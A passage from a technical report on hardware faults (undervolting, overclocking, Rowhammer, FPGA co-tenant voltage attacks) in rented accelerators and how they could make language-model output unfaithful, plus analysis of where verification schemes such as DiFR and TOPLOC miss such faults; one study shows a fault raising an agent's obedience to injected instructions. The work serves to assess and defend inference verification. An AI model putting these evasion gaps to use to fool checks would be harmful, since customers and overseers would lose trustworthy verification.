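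Accuracy figures also do not measure how many outputs changed, which depends on what the service returns. If it returns only the winning label, faults that alter the scores but not the label leave the inference faithful, because the customer receives exactly what the agreed model would have produced. If it also returns the scores, the same faults could make the output unfaithful without lowering accuracy. The undervolting studies show that ordinary users of a classifier would rarely notice such faults, but not that the outputs would pass a strict comparison with an honest run.

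The reassuring results may also depend on the type of network. In their training experiments, Omidi and colleagues found that undervolting changed MobileNetV3, a larger and deeper network, less than the others. They think its many nonlinear and pooling stages hide small errors before they reach the output. A pooling stage keeps only a summary of several neighboring values, such as the largest, so an error in one of the others disappears. Language models consist largely of linear layers, and Omidi and colleagues expect models with a higher proportion of these layers to hide fewer errors. They plan to test this.

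Omidi and colleagues had to repeat their multiplication a billion times to collect enough errors to study. A small classifier needs perhaps a few million multiplications per picture, whereas a language model needs billions per token. At the same rate of faults per multiplication, a language model's answer would contain far more errors than a classifier's. Most might still be harmless, but we cannot determine how many would be harmful from experiments on small image classifiers.

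### The missing evidence on data-center GPUs

None of these experiments used a data-center GPU serving a model. The overdrive work started on an AMD GPU, the Lightning team used consumer and laptop cards, and the undervolting studies used consumer desktop cards. Wang and Oswald list no voltage or clock attack on a data-center GPU in their survey. They expect problems in TEEs that include a GPU, but few such systems were commercially available when they wrote, so they could not test the possible attacks in practice.

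The closest published result uses a different mechanism, Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports the first systematic attack of this kind on Nvidia GPUs, carried out on an A6000 workstation card. The attack flipped eight bits in the card's memory, and the researchers used these flips to reduce the accuracy of machine-learning models. Rowhammer changes stored data, so a damaged weight can affect every answer until the software reloads the model. A timing violation in an arithmetic unit corrupts one calculation but leaves the stored model intact, so a later check of the weights would not detect it.

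The lack of published attacks is weak evidence that data-center GPUs are safe. They use the same kind of transistors and are subject to the same timing condition as any other chip. Few academic groups can afford to risk damaging such expensive hardware, and those who rent it usually cannot control its voltage. But the results from consumer cards give no good estimate of how often, if ever, a data-center GPU would return a wrong answer before it crashed. The AMD desktop processor in the CPU experiments, for instance, never returned a wrong result.

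The number format adds to the uncertainty. The RTX 3090 tests used a 32-bit format with 23 mantissa bits, while bfloat16 has only seven mantissa bits out of 16, so errors might reach the exponent more often in bfloat16. But a multiplier for shorter mantissas is a smaller circuit, and signals may pass through it quickly enough to avoid errors at a lower voltage. Only measurements on the actual hardware could show which effect is stronger.

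## Who can change the voltage or clock of a rented accelerator

The voltage and clock attacks on GPUs all required software with permission to change the chip's voltage or frequency. Who has that permission on a rented accelerator depends on what the customer rents.

| Form of rental | What the customer or tenant can change | What the host operator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Nothing about the hardware | Everything it has not passed on to the provider |
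| Container on a shared GPU | Normally nothing | Clock, power limit and memory error correction for the whole GPU |
| Virtual machine with a whole GPU | Clock speeds and, in principle, the power limit and memory error correction | Power supply, physical access, the server's management controller |
| Bare-metal server | The same, plus any CPU power controls that the firmware leaves open | Power supply, physical access, usually the management controller |
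| FPGA | The circuit on most of the chip | The part of the chip that manages the rest |

### What each form of rental allows

A customer with API access only sends prompts and receives replies. The provider makes every choice about the hardware or leaves it to the host operator.

Tenants have more direct access to the chip. The driver of an Nvidia GPU accepts commands that change the clock speeds, cap the power draw, or turn the memory's error-correcting code (ECC) on and off. ECC uses extra stored bits to detect and repair some memory errors. According to Nvidia's *Device Commands*, these commands need administrator rights, although an administrator can open some of them to other users. Administrators can also reset the GPU's count of memory errors to zero, so a verifier who relied on that count would be trusting whoever runs the machine.

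A tenant in a container on a shared GPU normally lacks the rights to change the GPU's voltage or clock, which protects the other tenants. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature lets operators split a Hopper or Blackwell GPU into up to seven partitions. Amazon Web Services tells customers in *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* that work on one partition cannot affect work on another, because each has its own memory, compute units and memory bandwidth.

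That list leaves out the clock. According to a reply in a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Does Multi-Instance GPUs (supported by A100) allow users to set clock*, a clock setting applies to the whole GPU and therefore to every partition. A forum reply is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Nvidia's list of commands, which mentions partitions for one of the other settings but only whole devices for clocks. So anyone who gained the right to change the clock for one tenant would change it for every tenant on that GPU.

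Nvidia also sells software that shares a GPU among virtual machines by giving each one a "virtual GPU". According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Software Management SDK User Guide* (2026), a tenant with a virtual GPU cannot read the physical chip's clock settings, temperature, power draw or memory-error counts. Even an honest startup serving a model this way would have little way to tell its customers what operating point the model ran at.

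A tenant whose virtual machine has a whole GPU to itself has much more control. Nvidia supports managing such a GPU only from inside that virtual machine, not from the hypervisor. According to AWS's *Optimize GPU settings on Amazon EC2 instances*, tenants can fix the clock speeds themselves on machines up to the P6-B300 type, which has Blackwell-generation GPUs. Crusoe, a smaller cloud company, gives similar advice in *Optimizing GPU performance* for all the Nvidia machines it rents out. Both companies present the setting as a way to get steady, fast performance.

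This permission does not amount to a fault attack. AWS's advice concerns clock speeds that the GPU officially supports, at which a healthy chip should compute correctly, and it does not cover voltage. The settings return to their defaults when the server restarts or reloads the driver, so an operator who restarts machines between customers can keep one tenant's settings from affecting the next.

Nvidia's rule complicates the Lightning attack, which assumes a hypervisor that controls the GPU's power settings. Nvidia's virtualization software does not support that control when the tenant has the whole GPU, but lack of support does not guarantee that the host cannot change the voltage or clock. The host operator still owns the power supply and the firmware, and PMFault changed a CPU's voltage through the server's management controller.

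A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, so the tenant runs the operating system directly on the machine and has administrator rights over the GPU driver. The host operator keeps physical access and usually control of the management controller, though a tenant with root access might be able to reach a poorly secured one, as PMFault did.

A startup that rents whole GPUs or bare-metal servers to sell model output can change the clock speeds itself, so a customer who wants assurance about the hardware has to check both the startup and the data center's owner.

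An FPGA tenant chooses the circuit as well as what runs on it. On its F2 machines, AWS reserves part of each FPGA for its own management logic and leaves the rest, up to 88% of the chip's usable resources, for the customer's design. Even the smallest F2 machine, which AWS introduced in *Announcing the general availability of Amazon EC2 F2.6xlarge* (2025), comes with a whole FPGA, so two customers never share one.

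### When one tenant's circuit disturbs another's

Researchers have studied what would happen if tenants shared a chip. Circuits on the same chip share a power supply, so when a large part of the chip starts switching at once, the surge of current makes the voltage sag. Signals in another tenant's circuit then slow down and may miss the clock edge, even though nobody has changed that circuit's voltage or clock settings.

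Boutros, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *Neighbors From Hell*, tested this on an Intel Stratix 10, then a state-of-the-art FPGA. They gave an attacker and a victim separate regions, each a little under half of the chip, and filled the victim's region with simple test circuits that recorded late signals. The attacker's circuits made the victim's signals arrive late at clock speeds that were safe according to Intel's design software. Keeping the two regions physically apart reduced the number of faults but did not stop them.

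Cloud providers scan customers' designs for known power-wasting circuits. A conventional scan would not flag two of the three attack circuits in the study. The third was a well-known type that scans do catch. At full strength it crashed the board, and the researchers had to turn the whole server off and on again.

Boutros and colleagues then put a deep-learning accelerator in the victim's region and had it classify 50,000 images with MobileNet-V1, a small image classifier. At the accelerator's rated clock speed, even their strongest attack did not reduce its accuracy. During an attack, they could still run it up to 18% faster than its rated speed without losing accuracy. At higher speeds accuracy fell quickly, and eventually the control logic failed and the accelerator could not finish classifying the images.

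At some speeds just short of the collapse, the network's scores differed from the correct ones, but its accuracy stayed the same. Any customer who received those scores would have received unfaithful output, as with the undervolted GPUs.

The result may also be partly due to the accelerator's design, which keeps all the model's weights on the chip. Boutros and colleagues point out that Deep-Dup, another group's attack, would not work on an accelerator like theirs because it corrupts weights as they move from external memory into an FPGA. Large language models rarely fit in the memory on a single chip, so they would usually lack this protection.

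*PWNN* (Xu, Meschkov and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2026) describes an attack circuit disguised as a harmless neural network. It behaves like any small classifier on ordinary inputs, but certain inputs make so much of its circuitry switch at once that the shared voltage drops. The team built it with a standard open-source tool from AMD, and it passed the manufacturer's design checks. Those checks inspect the circuit, but the harm comes mostly from the data the attacker feeds it.

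The victim in these experiments was an AES encryption circuit, not another model. On a small AMD development board, 19.5% of the encryptions were wrong. On a larger board, the average share of wrong encryptions rose from 2.8% with one copy of the attacking network to 99.5% with eight.

However, the strongest attack worked poorly for stealing keys because the method needs a fault in a single byte. With all eight copies running, only 1.1% of encryptions contained a usable fault, compared with 13.9% in the best case with fewer copies. A stronger disturbance might also be less precise for an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer from a model, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

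A disturbance can also reach a different kind of processor. In *DFAulted*, Mahmoud, Dervishi and colleagues used FPGA circuits to make an ordinary CPU in the same package multiply incorrectly. They note that components may share a power supply at the level of the chip, the board or even the data-center rack, and they cite work in which FPGAs, CPUs and GPUs on one power supply passed hidden signals to each other. But sending a signal requires only a measurable change in voltage, which is far less than a fault requires.

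The FPGA results do not carry over directly to GPUs. An FPGA tenant can build a circuit just to waste power, while a GPU tenant can only run programs on circuits the manufacturer designed. The GPU's power supply is also designed to handle heavy programs, and Nvidia GPUs adjust their own clocks within thermal limits. A tenant who rents a whole GPU does not share the chip with other tenants.

We don't know whether a demanding program on one partition of a GPU could disturb the arithmetic on another. The partitions share a clock and presumably a power supply, but AWS bases its promise that tenants cannot affect each other on their separate memory and compute units. Neither FPGA study tested a partitioned GPU.

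Even for FPGAs, the risk depends on cloud providers letting different customers share a chip. Xu and colleagues name AWS's F2 machines as an example of the setting they consider, but AWS gives each F2 chip to one customer. Boutros and colleagues were more careful, describing Amazon's earlier FPGA machines as single-tenant and shared FPGAs as something that several studies envisioned.

### Who would have a reason to cause faults

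A provider that can run any software it likes has little need for hardware faults. Suppose a customer pays for a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each. The provider could quantize the model, storing each weight in 8 bits instead, which cuts the memory the weights take up from 140 gigabytes to 70. Or it could secretly answer with an 8-billion-parameter model, which needs about a ninth of the arithmetic for each token.

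Undervolting is much less worthwhile for a provider. It saves only some of the energy used for each inference, and energy is only part of the cost of running a GPU. Lowering the voltage enough to cause errors would also risk crashes. A provider that wanted to falsify a particular answer could simply edit the text before sending it.

Faults are more useful to someone who controls the hardware but cannot change the software, such as a host operator whose tenant runs a model in a TEE. Wang and Oswald write that in the usual threat model for Intel's SGX, the attacker controls the hypervisor, operating system and startup firmware, and can start, pause or end the protected program at will. They also observe that fault attacks on GPUs often use software-accessible controls such as DVFS, while attacks on CPUs often involve physical tampering.

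The same reasoning applies to a provider that owns its servers and has promised its customers attested software. The provider can no longer swap the model without changing the attestation report, but a voltage fault could leave the report unchanged.

An intruder or a disloyal employee might have access to the management plane, the systems operators use to restart, update and monitor servers, but not to what the tenants run. Such a person could easily switch machines off, but everyone would notice. Occasional wrong answers from machines that seem healthy would take longer to trace, which might appeal to someone who wanted to damage confidence in a service. However, a person who cannot see the workload has no good way to choose which answers go wrong.

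A tenant could also have a motive to attack another tenant, such as a competitor. The attacker would have to share a chip with the victim and either run a power-wasting circuit, as in the FPGA studies, or control a clock that the victim also depends on. Cloud companies can remove most of this risk by giving each customer a whole chip, as AWS does with its FPGAs.

Some faults can happen without anyone intending them. On their new Stratix 10 card, Boutros and colleagues found that Intel's design software left a timing margin averaging 13% of the longest signal delay, with a range of 5% to 21%. They expect this margin to shrink as the transistors age. They also warn that an ordinary design with aggressive power saving could cause timing faults in itself or its neighbors, because parts of the circuit draw a surge of current when they suddenly switch on.

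Operators also have a commercial reason to overclock, as they do to undervolt. With no attacker present, the Stratix 10 accelerator ran 27% to 31% faster than its rating without losing accuracy. Boutros and colleagues recommend such overclocking, with sensors to detect late signals. An operator who overclocked without the sensors, or who tuned a whole fleet to match its best chips, could end up with some machines that occasionally compute wrongly.

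### How realistic the threat is

The best argument for ignoring deliberate faults is that hardly anyone has both a reason to cause them and the ability to target them. Most people who can change a GPU's voltage or clock can cheat more easily in software. A TEE can prevent a host operator from doing that, but it also prevents the operator from watching the computation, so any faults the operator caused would land more or less at random.

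Random faults had little effect on accuracy in either the Stratix 10 accelerator at its rated speed or Lightning's classifiers. An attacker who disturbs the voltage or clock more strongly is likely to crash the machine. None of these attacks targeted a data-center GPU serving a language model.

The best counterargument is that verification changes which kinds of cheating are easiest to get away with. Swapping the model carries almost no risk today because most customers have no way to detect it. If a scheme makes swapping detectable, a dishonest provider has to weigh faults against the remaining options. Similarly, researchers turned to voltage attacks on SGX because Intel had closed the easier routes into an enclave.

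Faults could also appeal to providers because they can pass for accidents. A provider has little excuse for serving the wrong model, but it can blame a miscalculation on a bad chip, which is often the real cause.

Random faults are also more harmful than average accuracy suggests. Even the smallest loss in Lightning's random-fault test means at least 19 extra wrong answers in every thousand. Those errors would be useless to an attacker who wanted a particular wrong answer, but they would matter a great deal to a customer who had paid for a guarantee about each answer.

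The first argument, that swapping the model is easier than causing faults, is clearly stronger for an ordinary API service with no verification. There, model swapping is a much greater concern for customers than voltage. The argument is much weaker as a defense of a scheme that promises faithful inference from an untrusted host operator, because such a scheme is meant to prevent model swapping.

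## What hardware faults do to language-model outputs

Researchers usually study how hardware faults affect a language model's answers by simulating the faults on a healthy chip. They run the model normally, run it again on the same input while software flips one or more bits partway through, and compare the two answers. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions of a 54-day training run to silent data corruption. Such accidents are rare and hard to trace, and they reveal little about how individual answers change. A November 2026 preprint examines deliberate faults on real hardware, where faults induced with physical access to edge-computing modules changed the behavior of small language models running on them.

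Fault simulations differ in how closely they imitate the chip. Flipping bits in a model's weights or intermediate values is fast enough to test the model on thousands of questions. Flipping bits in the registers that feed individual GPU instructions is slower, but it also reveals crashes. Simulating the chip gate by gate shows which wrong numbers a faulty circuit would produce, but it is far too slow for a whole language model.

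All of these studies assume that a fault has occurred and measure its effects, not how easily an attacker could cause it. Most choose the fault's location at random. This is realistic for a host operator who cannot see the tenant's computation, but it understates what a better-informed attacker could do. The studies usually assume the form of the error too. For example, *ReaLM* (2025), a study of arithmetic errors in language models, simulates timing violations with random bit flips, but errors on a real undervolted chip may be less evenly distributed.

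### One flipped bit in a GPU instruction

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the registers of an Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU, while it ran six small models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The models had between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters. The team ran each one 4,000 times, with one to eight randomly placed faults per run.

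The outcomes were classified as masked errors, which left the answer unchanged, silent corruption, or crashes. Silent corruption included any difference from the fault-free answer, even a single token. This criterion is close to the standard for faithful inference and much stricter than an accuracy score.

On average, 21.7% of the runs with one fault either crashed or gave a different answer, so nearly four in five faults had no visible effect. With eight faults, the figure was 85.6%, close to the roughly 86% expected if each fault acted independently (1 − 0.783^8).

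Most of the failures were crashes. In a further 3,000 single-fault runs on each model, Chai and colleagues found 200 silent corruptions. If that is the total for all six models, about 1% of faults silently changed the answer and about 20% crashed the program. At those rates, the chance that a run finishes with a wrong answer is about 1% with one fault and 2% with four. It is slightly lower with eight, because so few of those runs finish. The team's measurements also showed silent corruption leveling off while crashes kept rising as the number of faults grew.

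The outcome depended heavily on which instruction the fault hit. Integer instructions often calculate memory addresses, so an error in one tends to make the program access memory it isn't allowed to use, and the GPU stops it. Floating-point instructions do the model's arithmetic, and faults in them accounted for 59% of the silent corruptions. Shift, logic and address instructions were the most likely to cause a failure when hit, but language models rarely use them. The matrix multiplications and floating-point additions that models use constantly were among the least likely to cause one.

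The position of the bit mattered even more for silent corruption. Flips in the lower and middle bits of a 32-bit register changed the answer in at most about 1% of runs, while flips of the top exponent bit changed it in up to 24%. One such flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10^37.

These shares probably do not apply to an undervolted GPU. Chai and colleagues spread their faults over every kind of instruction, whereas in the undervolting experiments on Intel CPUs and an AMD GPU, multiplication failed before simpler operations did. Faults concentrated in the floating-point multipliers would cause fewer crashes and a larger share of silent errors. Some runs would still crash, because a voltage drop can also corrupt the integer multiplications used to compute memory addresses, as it did in the Plundervolt demonstration.

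### The wrong numbers a faulty GPU produces

Tung and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, simulated stuck gates in a GPU, so the errors came from the circuit's design rather than from randomly chosen bits. They ran 63 small test programs, mostly additions and multiplications, on a reduced model of the GPU with two of its processing blocks. About 25,000 cases ended in silent corruption and 28,000 in a detected error or a hang.

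Half of the wrong values were zero. Faults in the control logic often prevented a calculation, so the output memory kept its initial zeros. On a working server, that memory would more likely hold values from an earlier calculation, so the share of zeros may be specific to the test. Nearly all the other wrong values were ordinary-looking numbers, usually with several flipped bits. CPUs seem to behave differently, since Tung and colleagues cite a large survey in which 72% to 98% of bit-flip errors involved one bit.

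The lowest bits flipped most often and the exponent bits least often, which the team attributes to the exponent's simpler circuitry. Omidi and colleagues likewise saw mantissa errors on an undervolted RTX 3090. This pattern suggests that studies that flip bits at random overstate how often an arithmetic fault produces an enormous number, because random flips hit the top exponent bit as often as any other.

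The errors came in clusters because a GPU runs its threads in groups of 32 that share circuitry and perform the same instruction on different data. One faulty gate corrupted results at regular intervals, such as every fourth, eighth or sixteenth thread, depending on which unit had failed. Faults in the control logic often corrupted between 20% and 75% of a processing block's output, while faults in the arithmetic units usually corrupted much less. A single defect can therefore change many entries of a matrix, whereas most simulations of faults in language models change only one.

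Voltage faults may produce different error patterns from stuck gates. Tung and colleagues expect a slow gate to produce errors much like those of a stuck gate, because both kinds of error pass through the same circuitry, but they did not simulate slow gates. Tyagi and colleagues note that faults from small delays tend to appear only at particular voltages or frequencies. A low supply voltage also weakens every processing block that shares the supply, whereas a stuck gate affects one place on the chip.

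### How an error travels through the model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a chain of blocks. Each block calculates an adjustment and adds it to the list. Before each calculation, a normalization step rescales the list, in most recent models by dividing every entry by the root mean square of all n entries:

x_i → x_i / √((x_1² + … + x_n²) / n)

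After normalization, a moderate error in one entry barely changes the next calculation, but an enormous error dominates the list. Suppose the list has 3,072 entries, each about 1 in size. If a fault changes one entry to 10, normalization shrinks the others by less than 2%. If the fault changes that entry to 10,000, the others shrink to about 1/180 of their proper size. Very small errors can vanish before normalization, when the GPU rounds a result to 16 bits.

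Chai and colleagues measured how often an error at each stage of a model changed its answer. In most models, errors in the output of a normalization step changed the answer less than 2% of the time. For errors in the attention and feed-forward layers, the figure was roughly 3% to 6%. The last step, which computes a score for every possible next token, was the most sensitive. In the smallest Qwen3 model, more than 18% of errors there changed the answer.

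Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found a similar pattern in three larger models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. They flipped one bit per run and measured accuracy on 13 sets of questions. Faults in the early and middle blocks made little difference, but accuracy fell when the fault was in the last three or four blocks, where few later steps remain to dampen it.

Flipping the top exponent bit was again the most damaging. Microsoft's Phi model normally scored 84% on a set of yes-or-no questions. Flipping that bit in the 16-bit format float16 lowered its accuracy to 63%, while flipping any other bit left it at 80% or higher. A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in sixteen, which by itself would lower average accuracy by about 1.3 points. That equals the entire loss Huang and colleagues measured for random flips at the same stage. If real arithmetic faults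 rarely reach the exponent, their effect on accuracy could be considerably smaller. However, bfloat16 was the most fragile of the number formats the team compared, because more of its bits belong to the exponent.

An error that survives to the last step changes the text only if it changes which token the model picks. The wrong token then becomes part of the input for every later token. In one math problem, faults at most points in the answer left the result intact, but faults at two points lowered accuracy by up to 10%. Huang and colleagues suspect that at those two points the model was producing something essential, such as a number used later in the answer, rather than a filler word like "the".

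The multiple-choice tests were most sensitive to arithmetic faults that occurred while the model was generating the first token of its answer. This is partly because the tests scored only that token, whereas the first word of a chatbot's reply often matters much less.

A fault may also leave the current token correct but damage the attention cache, usually called the KV cache, so that the text goes wrong several sentences later. This cache stores intermediate values for every token the model has processed, and the model reuses them for each new token instead of recomputing them.

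When Huang and colleagues flipped bits directly in the cache, average accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. But the effect could differ greatly between layers. In Phi, accuracy was 82.5% with the fault in one layer's cache and 73.3% with it in the next layer's. Many servers keep the cached values for a prompt's opening, such as a company's standing instructions, and reuse them for later requests. A single miscalculation in those values could affect a series of answers, though Huang and colleagues did not test this.

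### Faults that pass and faults that stay

Huang and colleagues also compared passing arithmetic faults with lasting damage to a stored weight. They used programming problems, which the three models solved 42.4% of the time on average without faults. With one arithmetic fault while the model read the prompt, they solved 40.2%. With a damaged weight that stayed in place for the whole response, they solved 38.2%. (Errors in training divide in a similar way, since some fade and others do lasting damage, according to *TrainSDC* (2026).)

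Agents use a model repeatedly to carry out a task with software tools, which gives a lasting fault more chances to do harm and the agent more chances to recover. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left them flipped while the agent worked. They tested three models of 27 or 30 billion parameters in 6,814 runs, including runs without faults.

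The most obvious failure was a model that repeated a single token until it reached its length limit, and no agent recovered from this. When the model instead produced a badly formed command, the agent sometimes noticed the problem and tried again, but it still completed the task in at most about a quarter of such cases. In a test with smart-home commands, faults lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 71.4% and increased generated text by 51%, mostly through repetition. A customer billed by the token would be charged for the extra text.

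Some faults were much harder to notice because the model still produced fluent text and valid commands, but misread a number or changed a transaction without good reason. A check for garbled text would miss these errors, which a guarantee of faithful inference should exclude.

One fault also made an agent easier to manipulate. Rubey and colleagues chose it because it had caused an agent to obey a malicious instruction hidden in its data, then repeated all the tests with the same damaged weight. Successful manipulations rose from 31% to 43%, while completed ordinary tasks went from 56% to 58%. This fault is far from typical, since random faults had almost no effect on manipulation on average, but it shows that a fault can change one aspect of a model's behavior without making the model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks.

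### Memory attacks and the limits of ECC

Researchers have deliberately caused lasting faults with Rowhammer, which needs only an ordinary program running on the GPU. In 2025, *GPUHammer*, from the University of Toronto, showed that flipping one bit could reduce an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. All the flips it found were single-bit errors, which ECC can correct. Nvidia recommended turning ECC on, which can slow inference on the A6000 card it tested by up to 10%.

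The Toronto researchers believe that workstation cards of this kind store one byte of check bits with every 16 bytes of data. That is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flipped bits can look like a single error elsewhere, and the error-correction circuit then flips a correct bit and passes on wrong data without warning.

A year later, the same group showed in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) that ECC was not enough. They tested four workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, with ECC switched off and caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. The new flips included 387 double errors, which ECC can detect but not correct, and two triple errors, which it cannot reliably detect.

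With ECC on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, and each one made the card unusable until someone reset it. Triple errors also went undetected. Most of the damage that ECC could not repair therefore caused crashes, which an operator would notice. ECC would normally also have caught the two-bit weight faults that Rubey and colleagues simulated, so their results apply mainly to GPUs without ECC or to damage that ECC misses.

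Lin and colleagues also used the bit flips to take over the host computer with ECC switched on. This may be the more serious result for the faithfulness of a model's output, because someone who controls the host seldom needs hardware faults to change that output.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that large models mostly run on data-center GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, where the researchers have found no bit flips. In its August 2026 guidance, Nvidia recommends data-center products for users who need more assurance. It also warns against treating ECC as a complete defense, according to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers.

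Even perfect memory protection would not catch an arithmetic error. ECC calculates its check bits from whatever value is being stored. If a multiplier returns 6.1 when the right answer is 6.0, the memory stores 6.1 with check bits that match 6.1, and later reads detect no error. Intel's SGX had the same weakness because it encrypted wrong results in the same way as right ones.

| Where the error occurs | How long it lasts | What memory ECC does |
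|---|---|---|
| An arithmetic result used once | One calculation, unless it changes a token | Nothing |
| An arithmetic result saved in the attention cache | As long as the model uses that part of the cache | Nothing |
| A bit in the stored attention cache | As long as the model uses that part of the cache | Corrects one flipped bit, detects two |
| A bit in a stored weight | Until the software reloads the model | Corrects one flipped bit, detects two |

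Tung and colleagues simulated a GPU with ECC on its caches and main memory, and faulty logic still produced thousands of silent corruptions. *ReaLM* relies on ECC for memory faults and studies arithmetic errors separately. A GPU that reports no memory errors may therefore still be calculating wrongly, and a verifier who wants to rule that out has to check the calculation itself.

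## Checking by recomputation and activation fingerprints

To check a language model's reply by recomputing it, a verifier needs the prompt, the reply, the agreed settings and a copy of the model's weights. The provider's model had to generate the reply one token at a time, but the verifier already has the whole text, so its copy of the model can process the prompt and reply in a single pass and score every position.

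A single pass takes less processing time than writing the reply did. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it often handles tokens three to five times faster. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, a scheme for decentralized networks of GPU owners, estimate that a check takes about 1% as much work as the original inference. But their formula divides the length of the prompt by the length of the whole text, which gives 1% only when the reply is 99 times as long as the prompt. For ordinary requests, a fifth to a third seems a safer estimate.

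The verifier then compares the two runs position by position and accepts the reply if the differences stay within a tolerance. A smaller model, a software bug and a voltage fault all appear as differences between the two sets of numbers, so the verifier can catch the effects of undervolting even if it was not designed to.

However, a verifier cannot tell from a mismatch alone what caused it. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services that offered the same Llama model. Two of the three that differed most from the reference were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference.

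Replaying a reply also hides some of the damage from a brief fault, because the verifier feeds in the tokens that the provider returned, including any wrong ones. Suppose a fault makes the model write "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday" in an answer about trains, and the rest of the reply lists Thursday's departures. A healthy model given "Thursday" will also list Thursday's departures. Half the reply may be wrong, but the verifier finds only one unexpected token. A fault that damages the attention cache should leave more evidence, because the verifier builds its own clean cache.

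### Matching tokens with a shared seed

DiFR relies on both parties using the agreed random seed. For each possible next token i, the sampling software takes the model's score ℓ_i and adds a random number g_i, scaled by the temperature T, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice:

z_i = ℓ_i + T·g_i

The token with the highest total wins. The seed fixes every g_i, so the two parties can disagree only if their model scores differ. If the verifier's winner is token v and the provider returned token p, the DiFR score for that position is

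δ = z_v − z_p

The score is zero when the tokens match. If the verifier's totals are 12.4 for "Tuesday" and 12.3 for "Thursday", a provider that returned "Thursday" scores 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. If the totals were 12.4 and 7.4, the score would be 5, and rounding would be a much less likely explanation. A returned token that is not on the verifier's shortlist of permitted tokens gets an infinite score, which the method caps at a fixed maximum.

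Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts and replies of up to 512 tokens. They averaged the scores over batches of tokens and measured how well the averages separated honest runs from altered ones. When the provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits, 300 tokens were enough to rank an altered batch above an honest one more than 999 times in 1,000. Detecting compression of only the attention cache, to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

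Some honest runs match on fewer than 98% of tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the match rate was 97% when the provider used an A100 GPU and the verifier a newer H200, and 95% when the provider used different inference software. That software produced scores about as large as compressing the cache did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main definition of honest variation for that model. Including it would have made the tolerance wide enough to hide a real change to the service.

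A hardware fault about the size of a rounding error usually leaves the token unchanged and scores zero. The verifier misses the fault, but this matters little because the text is still faithful. Sometimes such a fault changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The score is then tiny, and an honest run could also have produced the reply.

A large fault can put a very unlikely token into the reply, which gives that position a high score, but it is less clear whether a verifier could act on one such token. In the tests on Llama 3.1 8B with matching hardware, about one honest token in 10,000 scored above 1.9, and a further four in 10,000 were missing from the verifier's shortlist. If the missing tokens are spread evenly, roughly one honest 500-token reply in six contains one. Most of these tokens presumably fall just below the shortlist's cutoff, so the verifier could also check how unlikely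 the token was. But Karvonen and colleagues say that single tokens typically carry too little information for a reliable decision, and all their detection results use batches.

DiFR's closest test to an occasional fault was a simulated software bug that made the sampler pick at random from the top 2 or top 32 tokens at 1% of positions, instead of using the model's scores. DiFR detected both versions on Llama with fairly small batches. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with honest runs from several hardware set-ups pooled together, the average DiFR score failed to detect the two-token version, but a statistic that counted only the most extreme scores separated buggy from honest batches perfectly at 10,000 tokens.

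A batch of 10,000 tokens contains about 100 positions where the bug was active. Hardware faults could be far rarer. If a fault changes one token in one reply out of 10,000, and each reply has 500 tokens, it affects one token in five million, which is 50,000 times rarer than the bug. Karvonen and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of replies because a systematic problem, such as the wrong weights, will show up in any reasonable sample, though this is not true of an isolated fault.

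### Fingerprints of intermediate values

Comparing tokens often misses small errors, because a slightly wrong score usually leads to the same token. Some schemes therefore have the provider record part of the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes to produce each token.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the output of the model's last layer once every 32 new tokens. It encodes these values and their positions as a polynomial that takes up 258 bytes. Storing the layer's full output for all 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes.

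The fingerprint uses the largest activation values because rounding affects those least. A value near zero is often the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small change in either can alter it completely. In 2,000 test replies, the exponents of the 128 largest values at the 2,048th token matched exactly in 99.5% of cases.

To check a reply, the verifier reruns it and compares the 128 values at each recorded point. The table gives the limits for bfloat16 and the worst results from honest runs across two types of GPU and several versions of the attention software.

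| Measure | Limit for acceptance | Worst honest result |
|---|---|---|
| Values whose exponents disagree, out of 128 | 38 | 28 |
| Average mantissa difference among the rest, in rounding steps | 10 | 6.3 |
| Median mantissa difference among the rest, in rounding steps | 8 | 4 |

A secretly altered prompt produced at least 67 exponent mismatches, and a different model at least 125. The scheme had no false positives or false negatives in these tests.

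The wide gap between honest and dishonest runs makes it easy to catch a swapped model, but it also lets some hardware faults go undetected. A fault that corrupts one of the 128 values adds at most one exponent mismatch. If only the mantissa is affected, the value is off by at most 127 steps, which raises the average by at most about one. Even the worst honest run in the table would still pass with such a fault. An error fails the check only if it spreads to many of the recorded values, as a very large error in an earlier layer might.

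TOPLOC can also miss faults that occur between or after the points it records. A fault that affects only a token between two recorded points leaves no trace unless it damages the attention cache. TOPLOC records the last layer's output, just before the step that scores every possible next token. Chai and colleagues found that errors in that scoring step changed the answer most often. A fault there could change the token while every recorded value stayed correct. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC does not check sampling and that subtle changes to a model are much harder to detect than large ones. Even 8-bit inference differed from bfloat16 by only a small margin.

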